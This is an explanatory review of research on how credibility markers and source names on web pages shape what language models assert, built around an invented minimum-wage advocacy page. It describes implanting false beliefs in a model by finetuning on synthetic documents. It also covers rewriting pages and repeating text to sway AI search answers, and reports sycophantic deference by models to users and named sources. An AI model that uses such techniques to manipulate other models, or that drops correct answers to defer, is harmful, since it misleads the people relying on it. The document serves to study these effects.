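# How credibility markers on partisan web content shape what language models believe

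## Trust signals on web pages and what it means for a model to believe something

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many of them also search the web while they answer. Their answers therefore depend on pages that people wrote, often to persuade. Credibility markers are features of a web page, other than the content of its claims, that signal it deserves trust. Examples include an institution's name, an expert's byline, a badge and a list of references. An advocacy page, which someone publishes to win support for a position, party, candidate or government, can carry all of them. Researchers have begun to ask whether these markers lead models to present one side of a contested question as settled fact. A question is contested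 when informed people or competent authorities disagree about it and no accepted test has settled it.

### The parts of a page

In this invented example, a state is about to vote on a minimum wage of $20 an hour, and economists disagree about how many jobs it would eliminate, if any. A web page is headlined "A $20 minimum wage will cost the state 90,000 jobs". The page has a logo at the top for the Tillbrook Institute for Wage Research, whose web address ends in .org. The byline reads "Janet Pruitt, PhD, Senior Fellow", and a green badge beside it reads "Reviewed by the Tillbrook Academic Council". The article ends with thirty-one references, nine of them to the institute's own earlier reports. The footer, in small grey type, contains a disclosure, which is a statement of who paid for a page or whose interests it serves: "Tillbrook receives support from members of the State Restaurant Alliance."

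The last part is a set of labels for machines in the page's source code, which human readers don't see. The labels use a shared vocabulary called schema.org, which lets a publisher declare a page's type, author and reviewer. Tillbrook's web developer has entered "ScholarlyArticle" as the type and put the Academic Council in the "reviewedBy" field. No outside body had to approve either entry.

The 90,000 figure could still be right. Pruitt may be a careful economist, and the council may have read every line. But a union-funded centre, or someone who had done no research, could publish the opposite headline with the same kind of logo, badge and bibliography. The disclosure, which is the least visible thing on the page, is the only part that gives a reader grounds for caution.

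### Pretraining and retrieval

The Tillbrook page can reach a chatbot's answer by two routes. One is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text drawn mostly from the web. A crawler copies the page, and extraction software keeps the running text but discards the code and often the footer. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts this page and many others slightly better. After training, the model has no stored copy of the page to look up.

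The other route is retrieval. When a user asks about the ballot measure, a search tool fetches pages on it, and the system gives the model their text along with the question, without changing the model's weights.

A marker can have an effect through one route and none through the other. In retrieval, the badge may sit a few lines from the claim, and the model can take both into account if the search tool passed on the whole page rather than a three-sentence excerpt. In pretraining, the badge can matter only if training ties it to the claim. Extraction may have removed the badge, or forty other sites may have copied the 90,000 figure without it. The routes also interact, because a model that saw many accurate pages from institutes in pretraining could lean towards the next institute it retrieves. An experiment on retrieval therefore has to rule out the influence of earlier learning. Schuster,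 Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?* by asking about fictional people, places and organisations, about which no model had learned anything.

### Belief as behaviour

Here, a model "believes" a claim if it asserts the claim, or assigns it high probability, across varied ways of asking. The word implies nothing about consciousness. The questions need to vary because a single answer can mislead. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is an inverse square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

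They test what they call belief depth in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that touch on it only indirectly. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument. They also use simple classifiers called linear probes to check whether the model's internal activity on the false claim resembles its activity on true statements.

The same study offers the clearest evidence that the two routes can differ in depth. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In one condition, they stated the fact in a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), using the most convincing of twenty drafts. In another, they trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal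 number of ordinary web pages. Both methods changed the model's behavior. For instance, after training on the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, the model used that temperature in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven.

The two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The model often gave up claims from the prompt but mostly kept claims from the documents, except those that contradicted basic science. These conditions differ from the Tillbrook case, since a system prompt is not a retrieved web page, and 40,000 documents about one fact are far more exposure than one institute's website provides.

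With belief defined this way, four outcomes come apart that people often run together:

1. *Citing the page.* The answer lists Tillbrook among its sources, perhaps only for the date of the vote.
2. *Repeating the claim with attribution.* "The Tillbrook Institute, which restaurant owners help to fund, estimates a loss of 90,000 jobs." This sentence is true even if the estimate is bad.
3. *Stating the claim as fact.* "The measure would cost the state about 90,000 jobs."
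4. *Holding the claim when no page is supplied.* With search switched off, and across several phrasings of the question, the model still gives the job losses as settled.

Citations are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether the model adopted the claim. A model may state the claim as fact only because of the retrieved text, and the claim may be gone in the next conversation. The model comes closest to belief when it holds the claim without any page in its context. Even then, Tillbrook may not be the cause, since thousands of other pages may have made the same claim. Tracing the cause requires training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training documents produced a given answer. A model can also hold the claim without ever having cited the page, so these outcomes don't have to occur in order.

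### What people do with a source's name

Most experiments on how models respond to sources are based on one with Yale undergraduates. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students short articles on four current disputes and varied only the source named at the end. An article on whether a practical atomic submarine could be built was attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, for others. Before the experiment, 93.7% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

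Right after reading, opinion moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases when it carried a trusted name and 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one. On the submarine question, the figures were 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The name affected whether students accepted the material but had little effect on how well they learned it. They averaged 3.36 out of four quiz items right with trusted names and 3.26 with distrusted ones.

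Four weeks later the gap in opinion had disappeared. Agreement with trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of roughly 12% and 14%. This late rise is called the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss proposed that readers remember the content but gradually stop connecting it with the source that gave them a reason to reject it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a 2021 study of warnings on false news, applies the same idea to "disputed" tags, which readers can stop connecting with the story they warn about. In pretraining, a claim may also remain after its label is gone, but the comparison is limited because a student forgetting over a month differs greatly from a training corpus that has lost its footers.

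As the Yale researchers noted, no group in their experiment read an unsigned article, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. This condition is easy to add when testing models, and Schuster and colleagues included it by comparing named sources with the words "No source available". They measure source preference, the change in a model's answer when only the stated source of a claim changes.

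They also borrowed two terms from *Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999), which treats credibility as a reader's perception rather than a property of what is read. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, and reputed credibility on what third parties report. For the web, Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* gives an address ending in .org as an example of presumed credibility and a magazine's award as an example of reputed credibility. Tillbrook's address and the word "Institute" work through presumed credibility. Its badge imitates reputed credibility, but the reviewing council belongs to the institute and so is not a third party. Tseng and Fogg also describe surface credibility, which comes from a quick look at the design, and experienced credibility, which comes from dealing with a source over time and so isn't available to a first-time visitor to the Tillbrook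 page.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) consider how readers ought to treat such signals in *Epistemic Vigilance*, drawing on evolution and philosophy. They argue that because people depend on what others tell them, and others sometimes gain by misleading them, humans have mental mechanisms that watch for misinformation. Some of these mechanisms assess the source and others assess the content. A reliable informant has to be both competent and benevolent, meaning they intend to share what they know. On the Tillbrook page, the doctorate, the badge and the references all bear on competence, while only the disclosure bears directly on motive.

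Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but compatible with trust. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to collide with them but still watch where others are going. A rival view holds that people accept whatever they hear and doubt it only afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about Hopi words, each followed by a signal for true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the falsity of a sentence about a Monishna had no consequences for anyone. When other psychologists later used statements whose falsity did have consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. In *Speakers are honest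 because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) goes further and argues that this checking is a large part of what keeps speakers honest. If he is right, publishers have less reason to earn badges when readers stop checking them.

Badges and labels affect how credible people say something looks. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Rahman, 2026) pooled 18 experiments with 14,188 participants and found that cues about the source, or about other users' reactions, raised perceived credibility by about 0.3 standard deviations. Authoritative sources had more effect than other kinds of source. It is less clear whether readers change their minds about the world, and the two best-known kinds of test give conflicting results.

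In the field test reported in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) paid a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that puts a green or red shield beside news sites according to their reliability. Among 3,337 survey respondents, the shields did not reduce belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and Black Lives Matter, and the study was large enough to rule out even small effects. On average, the 968 people whose browsing the researchers could follow did not move to better sources. Most of them had visited no unreliable news sites in the preceding weeks, so there was little to improve. The tenth with the worst news diets did seem to improve, though the researchers had not originally planned that analysis.

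Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, got a more favourable result from a simulated social network with 415 participants. Numerical credibility badges on accounts raised belief in true claims and lowered it in false ones. But participants also had their own scores, which fell when they shared falsehoods, and every post had comments that correctly affirmed or refuted it. The badge scores tracked truth only weakly, averaging 55 out of 100 on true posts and 42 on false ones. Prike and colleagues think the badges worked partly by reminding participants to consider accuracy.

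People can evidently notice a label without changing their beliefs. Research on models also needs to separate recognising a marker from being influenced by it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ask a model which of two sources has the better record, and in a separate session ask it which of their conflicting reports to accept. They then swap the records and check whether the model's choice changes with them. Cue influence is how much the final answer changes when one marker changes, and a model's ability to recognise the marker is not enough to determine it.

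### How much a badge is worth

Suppose that 60% of reliable pages carry a "reviewed by" badge and 50% of advocacy pages do. Suppose also that a reader starts at even odds on which kind of page this is. (Treating the two as exclusive is a simplification, since an advocacy page can be accurate.) Among 100 reliable pages and 100 advocacy pages, 60 and 50 respectively have the badge. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives:

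P(reliable | badge) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 55%

The badge has raised the reader's probability that the page is reliable from 50% to about 55%. The size of that change depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 1.2. If only 5% of advocacy pages had the badge, and the rate on reliable pages stayed the same, the probability would rise to 92%. A marker that anyone can easily copy should therefore count for little, even if it is common on reliable pages. Five independent markers with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise the probability to 71%, but markers on the same page are seldom independent, so together they usually add less than that. For example, whoever added Tillbrook's badge probably also filled in the "reviewedBy" field.

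TRUSTe's privacy seal is a real case in which the ratio ran the wrong way. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) applies the same rule to the privacy seals that commercial sites displayed in the 2000s. A seal should raise a reader's confidence only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman measured site quality with automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. The tests signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to count the junk mail and installed the sites' downloads to look for spyware. His summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, covers more than 500,000 popular sites and reports that 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. A stricter rival seal, BBBOnline, did carry some positive information.

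TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if true, these statements don't answer the objection, because they don't compare certified sites with uncertified ones. A fairer complaint is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. Edelman concedes this but argues that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

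Trusting a marker can be reasonable. Tseng and Fogg describe two opposite mistakes. The gullibility error is believing a source that lacks credibility, and the incredulity error is rejecting one that deserves belief. A model that relied slightly more on Tillbrook because of its badge would be sensible. If the badge led it to state the 90,000 figure as fact, it would be treating a ratio of 1.2 as proof. A model that ignored markers altogether would trust a national statistics office no more than an anonymous post.

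The right weight can also change over time. Edelman predicted that a seal first used by good sites will attract worse ones while slow learners continue to trust it. A language model could be one of these slow learners. If badges were rare on advocacy pages when its training text was written and have since become common, the model may still give them their old weight on every page it retrieves.

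## Disputed questions answered from real web pages: the ConflictingQA experiment

A web search on whether aspartame is linked to cancer returns pages on both sides. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran the first direct test of which pages a language model follows when they disagree. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs disputed yes-or-no questions with real pages arguing for each answer. A page's relevance to the question affected whether the model followed it far more than scientific references or a neutral tone did.

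### Collecting the questions and pages

The researchers had GPT-4 write questions for each of 191 categories, ranging from oncology to constitutional law. Examples are "Can nuclear power solve climate change?" and "Is unlimited vacation time beneficial for employees?" A second model turned each question into opposing statements, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful". The researchers took the top twenty Google results for each side.

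A search for "aspartame is safe" also brings up pages that argue the opposite. Wan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 and Claude Instant, a small model from Anthropic, judge which answer each page supported, and kept only the pages on which the two agreed. From each page they used the passage of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) that best matched the question. The version of the dataset for testing Meta's Llama 2 had 238 questions and 2,208 passages, which averaged 365 words. Some pages were poor. For example, one about praying mantises mistakenly describes the body of a "mannitol", a sugar alcohol.

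Some of the questions are vague rather than contested. For example, coral snakes live in Africa if the name includes Old World species. Pages disagree about whether Florida panthers are close to extinction partly because the pages were written in different years.

### Scoring a passage

In each trial, the model read two passages with opposite answers and had to reply "Yes" or "No", using only the information in them. A passage's persuasiveness is its win rate:

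win rate = trials in which the model gives the passage's answer / all trials with that passage

The experiment paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and ran every pair in both orders, because the order of passages can affect a model's answer. A passage paired with six opposing passages would have twelve trials, and if the model sided with it in nine of them, its win rate would be 75%.

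The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and WizardLM). All five date from 2024 or earlier and are far less capable than the models people use at the end of 2026.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate the credibility of single passages from one to five. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so a model's rating of a passage was a poor guide to whether the model would adopt its answer.

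### Two analyses, and why only one shows cause

One analysis looked for features of the unedited passages that correlated with high win rates. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary showed no relationship. Positive sentiment and predictable wording had small effects that varied between models. The best predictor was a passage's similarity to the question, measured by converting both texts to lists of numbers and comparing them. Similarity correlated strongly with win rate in every model except GPT-4, for which only 38 passages were available, compared with 242 to 334 for the others.

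This kind of correlation can't show that a passage's relevance makes it persuasive. Passages that closely match a question may also answer it most bluntly, and the bluntness could persuade the model instead.

The other analysis deals with this by editing a passage and running it against the same opponents again. Anything about the passage that the edit leaves alone can't explain a change in its win rate. Since any edit might have some effect, the researchers compared each one with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. They made ten edits, all to passages that supported "Yes":

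- *Relevance.* They put a line at the top naming the question, added one sentence making the answer obvious, added sentences full of keywords, or rewrote the whole passage to address the question.
- *Style.* They added scientific references, background information, or a made-up author's name and phone number, or rewrote the passage to sound more objective, more technical or more confident.

The relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the style edits either had no effect or lowered them. The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in a chart.

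### One page, edited two ways

In one passage about landline telephones, the writer recommends the phone on the reader's desk as "probably more secure than a cell phone" and advises using it to verify strange requests. The writer then complains that telephone companies want to drop landlines because they cost so much to maintain.

The simplest relevance edit puts one line above the text that states the question, such as "The following text is about the question: Are landlines more secure than cell phones?" This line contains no evidence or argument. To use invented numbers, if the passage won 4 of 10 trials with "Thanks for reading!" and 7 of 10 with the new first line, the line's effect would be 30 percentage points.

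The researchers print the "objective" version of this passage, and it differs from the original in more than tone. It is much shorter and leaves out the advice about strange requests. It also weakens "probably more secure" to "may offer more secure communication" and adds a reason, that hackers have targeted landlines less. If this version won less often, the cause could be the neutral tone, the weaker claim or the missing material. The experiment shows only that the rewriting as a whole caused the change.

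The edit that added scientific references has a similar problem. Claude Instant wrote the references without being given any real studies to cite, so a model that gave them no weight wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Relevance edits can also add a claim, as when they insert a sentence that makes the answer obvious. The line naming the question is the cleanest evidence for the main finding because it changes so little else.

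### Limits of the test

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people find important. Their evidence about people comes from earlier studies of how people judge websites. They did not ask people to judge these passages, so their comparison of models with people is looser than the one between edits.

The required one-word answer is a bigger limitation, because a model could not reply that experts disagree or attribute a claim to its source. The win rate shows which side a model picks when forced to choose, but not whether it would present that side as settled in an unrestricted answer. *MillStone* (2025), a later study of how models respond to arguments on controversial issues, rejected ConflictingQA for its own purposes because the wording of the prompts might strongly bias the response.

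The experiment varied the style of the text but not badges or the publisher's identity, which is its main limit as evidence about credibility markers. The researchers extracted only the text, leaving out web addresses, dates and page headings. If the Tillbrook page had been in the collection, the models would have read a few hundred words about wages and jobs, without the headline or the .org address. The badge and the funding disclosure would probably have been missing too, since neither is part of the argument. The closest thing to a byline in the experiment was an invented author with a phone number but no title or employer. Measuring the effect of naming a source requires separate experiments, such as the one by Schuster and colleagues.

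### Newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated the editing experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *ConflictScore* (2026) reuses the dataset with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but it tests how well models handle conflicts between documents, not which documents persuade them.

The closest newer experiment is *What Gets Cited* (2026). It gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, two sources at a time and recorded which one the answer cited first. It varied 18 features of the sources over 252,000 trials. Martinez (2026) reports in a survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, that relevance and position in the list had the most influence. In every model, listing a source first rather than second multiplied its odds of being cited first by more than 1,700.

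Relevance therefore still seems important, at least for citations. We don't know whether newer models still disregard references and tone when they choose between two answers.

### Being visible and being believed

Research on generative engine optimisation, the rewriting of web pages so that AI search tools feature them more prominently, seems to contradict Wan and colleagues on references. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 queries, gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each and had it write an answer with citations. Then they rewrote one of the five pages and measured how its share of the answer changed. Their main measure counts the words in sentences that cite the page and gives more weight to sentences near the beginning of the answer.

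Unedited pages scored an average of 19.3. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%, and adding statistics or citations also helped. Statistics worked best on questions about law and government, followed by debate questions. When the researchers added a claim of a "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" over ten years to a page answering "Should robots replace humans in the workforce?", the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. In a test with Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

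These results and the ConflictingQA results can both be right because they measure different things. If an answer quotes the robot page at length but concludes that robots should not replace people, the page does well on visibility but loses the trial in Wan's experiment. Some citations do not even support the sentence they are attached to. Martinez describes a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which only 74.5% of citations did.

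Later tests also cast doubt on the gains in visibility. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tried rewrites of this kind in six domains and measured how early the answer cites a page. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain brought a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. One domain consisted of 142 debate questions with web snippets on both sides. The table shows the results for that domain next to the original scores. In the last two columns, a positive number means the answer cited the page that many places earlier on average.

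| Change to the page | Original visibility score (19.3 if unedited), GPT-3.5 | Change in citation rank on debate questions, GPT-4o mini | Same, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 27.2 | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| Added citations | 24.6 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Best position in the list given to the model | not tested | +1.54 | +0.56 |

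Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure, since a model may devote many words to a page without preferring it. They also argue that the original scores already supported their view, because those scores fall once position is taken into account. This second argument is less convincing, because the score for quotations drops only from 27.8 to 27.2, still well above the score of an unedited page.

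Martinez points out that the original gains apply only to a page that the search tool has already retrieved. In SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents that included the retrieval step, rewriting the body of a page made the final answer about 6% less likely to cite it, because the rewriting made pages harder for the search stage to find. Other methods have done better on pages already retrieved. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes a system that learns rewriting rules from a search engine's choices and reports consistent gains with Gemini, GPT and Claude models.

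The most recent test used live web pages and newer models. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published six versions of a product page for each of 80 fictional brands, one unedited and five rewritten by different methods. They then asked ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok to rank the versions. The version with added statistics came first for only 5% to 11% of brands, less than the one in six that chance would give, although its average rank was better than that of the unedited page. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the same text without web access, most often put the unedited version first. An automated check flagged all 80 pages with added statistics for numbers that the product specifications did not support. (Whether a model notices false statistics is a separate question.)

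*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) covers markers closer to Tillbrook's, including author boxes and schema.org labels. Websites with these features receive more citations from AI search tools than websites without them. But among pages of the same website, those with the features receive no more citations than those without, and at equal search rank they receive slightly fewer. The websites that add these features probably receive more citations because they differ in other ways. These findings are correlations, though, so they can't rule out an effect of the markers.

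## Government, newspaper or anonymous user: how the name of a source changes the answer

Wan and colleagues left publishers' names out of their passages, so their experiment could not measure a name's effect. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 language models two conflicting versions of a fact, each under a different source's name, and measured how far the names changed the answer. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But showing a model the less favoured source's version twice reversed the preference.

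### Invented facts and invented sources

When the facts are fictional, a model cannot answer from what it learned about the question in pretraining. Schuster and colleagues made the sources fictional too. If a model chooses the US Census Bureau's answer over a blogger's, the choice may reflect what it learned about the Census Bureau in particular, and we would learn little about how it treats government agencies in general.

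The facts came from NeoQA, an existing dataset of made-up people, places, organisations, products and events. One entry describes Sarah Kim, a small business owner born on 15 October 1986. The researchers made copies of each entry with one detail changed. In one copy, Kim's birth date is 14 August 1987. They built 7,440 conflicting pairs from 373 entries. When no sources were named, the models chose the altered version 48.7% to 53.6% of the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

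The government sources had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights". The newspaper names followed the patterns of real American titles but used fictional places, as in "Hearthview District Daily Sun". The private individuals had common American names, such as Natalie Kennedy, and the social media users had random handles, such as @GrantedMortal7505. None of these sources has a track record, so a model can judge them only by the wording of the name. The wording was enough for the models to identify the type of source at least 98% of the time.

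All 13 models come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and anyone can download their weights. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters.

### The source preference formula

In each trial, the model saw the two versions as tables, each with its source at the top, followed by a question such as "What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?" and two possible answers. The researchers did not collect written replies. They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer and calculated:

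source preference = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

A is the answer in the first source's table. C is the prompt with both tables and no sources, and C′ is the same prompt with the sources added. Subtracting the probability of A given C from its probability given C′ removes any lean the model had without the source names.

Many models lean towards an answer because of where its table appears, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without source names a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 60% when its table comes first and 40% when it comes second. The researchers then name the Civil Registry as the source for 1986 and @GrantedMortal7505 as the source for 1987, and the probabilities rise to 75% and 50%. The model's preference for the registry on this pair is the average of the two increases, 15 and 10 points, which is 12.5 points. The published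 scores are averages over the whole dataset.

### The ranking

Every model's preferences formed a consistent order. A model that favoured government over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals, also favoured government over individuals. The models also largely agreed with each other, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.74. Of the 13 models, 11 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking has government first and newspapers second, with named people and social media users together at the bottom. Rewording the instructions or relabelling the answers did not change this ranking.

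Even tables credited to a random handle did better than tables labelled "No source available", but that label may read as a warning. When the researchers deleted it and stopped mentioning sources in the instructions, almost all the models still favoured tables from institutions, though less strongly. An individual's name helped in only some models. This second test is closer to an ordinary unsigned web page, since few pages state that they have no source.

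All the models also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. To check that the models were not just responding to a big number, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. Academic titles had only a weak effect, with most models slightly favouring "Prof. Evan Mason" over "Mr. Jared Baker". Newspapers from the same place as the subject of the question had a similarly small advantage.

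Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. They made 195 comparisons, covering 15 contrasts between sources in each model. In 139 of them, the model favoured the same source when asked as it did when resolving conflicts, but more strongly. In 38, it significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when resolving conflicts. Asking a model which source is more credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict which source's claims it will adopt.

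Forcing a model to choose between two answers could create preferences that would not otherwise appear, so the researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This is a reasonable reply when two unknown sources disagree about a birthday. With sources named, nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of about 12% or less, and seven of those gave it less than 4%. Three of the Qwen models and the largest Llama gave it between 40% and 56%. The ranking of sources barely changed, and 11 models kept the same order.

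### Repetition against credibility

The next experiment set a government agency against social media users, the most and least favoured types. The agency always had one table. The researchers presented the other side in three ways:

- *Two users, two tables.* Two different users each had a table with the same contents. All 13 models now preferred the users' version, and the average preference moved by 33.9 points.
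- *Two users, one table.* Both users' names stood above a single table. The models stayed with the government, and the preference moved by only 6.2 points.
- *One user, two tables.* The same user's table appeared twice. All the models preferred the repeated version, and the preference moved by 30.0 points.

The models gave more weight to a table repeated by one user than to a table shared by two users, the opposite of what counting sources would suggest. They were therefore responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. Most models even gave more weight to a repeated table with no source than to a table that appeared once with a named source. Schuster and colleagues compare this with the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate because they have seen it before.

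The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. These instructions weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

Further training worked better on Gemma 3 4B, the one model on which they tried it. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student". The teacher saw a conflict with each table once, and the student saw the same conflict with one table repeated. Training pushed the student towards the teacher's probabilities by reducing this quantity:

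loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original ones, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

The training examples used only newspapers and named people as sources, while the test used governments and social media users. In tests that paired a government table with an unsourced one, the training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government table fell less, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the other table came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government table rose from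 3.4 points to 9.1.

The method preserves the model's existing ranking, even if that ranking is wrong. After training, the model also treated two users with separate tables more like two users sharing one, so it may discount real corroboration along with copying. We also don't know whether the method works on real web pages, which usually repeat each other in different words.

### Stated accuracy and lookup tools

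The models in these experiments had no prior knowledge to weigh against the sources. Two papers from September and October 2026 used newer models and real exam questions, so the models had to weigh a named source against an answer they already favoured. Both drew on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked each question plainly and then again with one sentence added, which stated that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. They collected 220,000 answers in English and four Indian languages. Their main measure covers only questions that the model got right the first time, and counts how often it switched to the wrong option that the sentence named. The switch rate was 41.1% when the sentence credited "a subject expert" and 12.5% when it credited "most people who saw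 this question". In another version, the sentence described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time:

| Model | Switched when source "20% correct" | "50% correct" | "90% correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated figure. Qwen followed usually wrong sources about as often as usually right ones, and GPT-5.4 mini mostly kept its own answer regardless.

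Sometimes a model should switch to the answer a source gives. Suppose a model gives its own answer to a four-option question a probability of 70% and each of the other options 10%. A source then names one of the other options. Assume that when the source is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the wrong options. If it is right 90% of the time, the probability of the option it names rises to 75% by Bayes' rule, and the model should switch. If it is right only half the time, the probability rises to 25%, and the model should keep its answer. By this standard, Gemma's jump at 90% makes more sense than Qwen's flat line, even though it produced more wrong answers. However, the 90% was only a phrase in the prompt, and the models had no way to check it.

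The models in this test had to answer with a single letter, without extended reasoning. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often an irrelevant sentence moved a model to the same wrong option, so the smallest percentages in the table may be noise.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, and researchers often explain it as a bid for the user's approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) suspected that models adopt claims in the prompt whoever makes them. To test this, they added a false claim to questions that a model could answer correctly and varied the claim's source. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

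A credible outside source, such as a professor or a standard textbook, changed the models' answers far more often than the user's belief did. The user's belief had somewhat more influence than an unnamed third person's. The models adopted a source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's. The user's influence seems to have had little to do with gaining approval, since their claim had about the same effect when the researchers told the models that only a private grader would see the reply.

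When a model called an official lookup tool itself, the tool's answer was among the most influential. But most models shifted nearly as much when the user merely reported that the tool had returned that answer.

Shapira and colleagues show why it is risky to train models to defer less. They compared how often models adopted suggestions, half of which corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. In two small open models, the researchers then disabled 1,000 weights that supported deference to the user. The models also became less responsive to reliable outside sources, including when those sources were right.

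### The user or the document

Two earlier studies, both with a first author named Li, seem to contradict each other on whether models favour what the user tells them or what a retrieved document contains.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, found that models favour text from the user over text from a database. They took encyclopedia passages that answer a question and made altered versions with a false answer. Each prompt contained both versions, one presented as database text and the other as part of the user's message. All six models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, made more errors when the user supplied the false version. With the database text first, Mistral was wrong 19.8% of the time when the user's passage was false and 2.5% of the time when the database's was.

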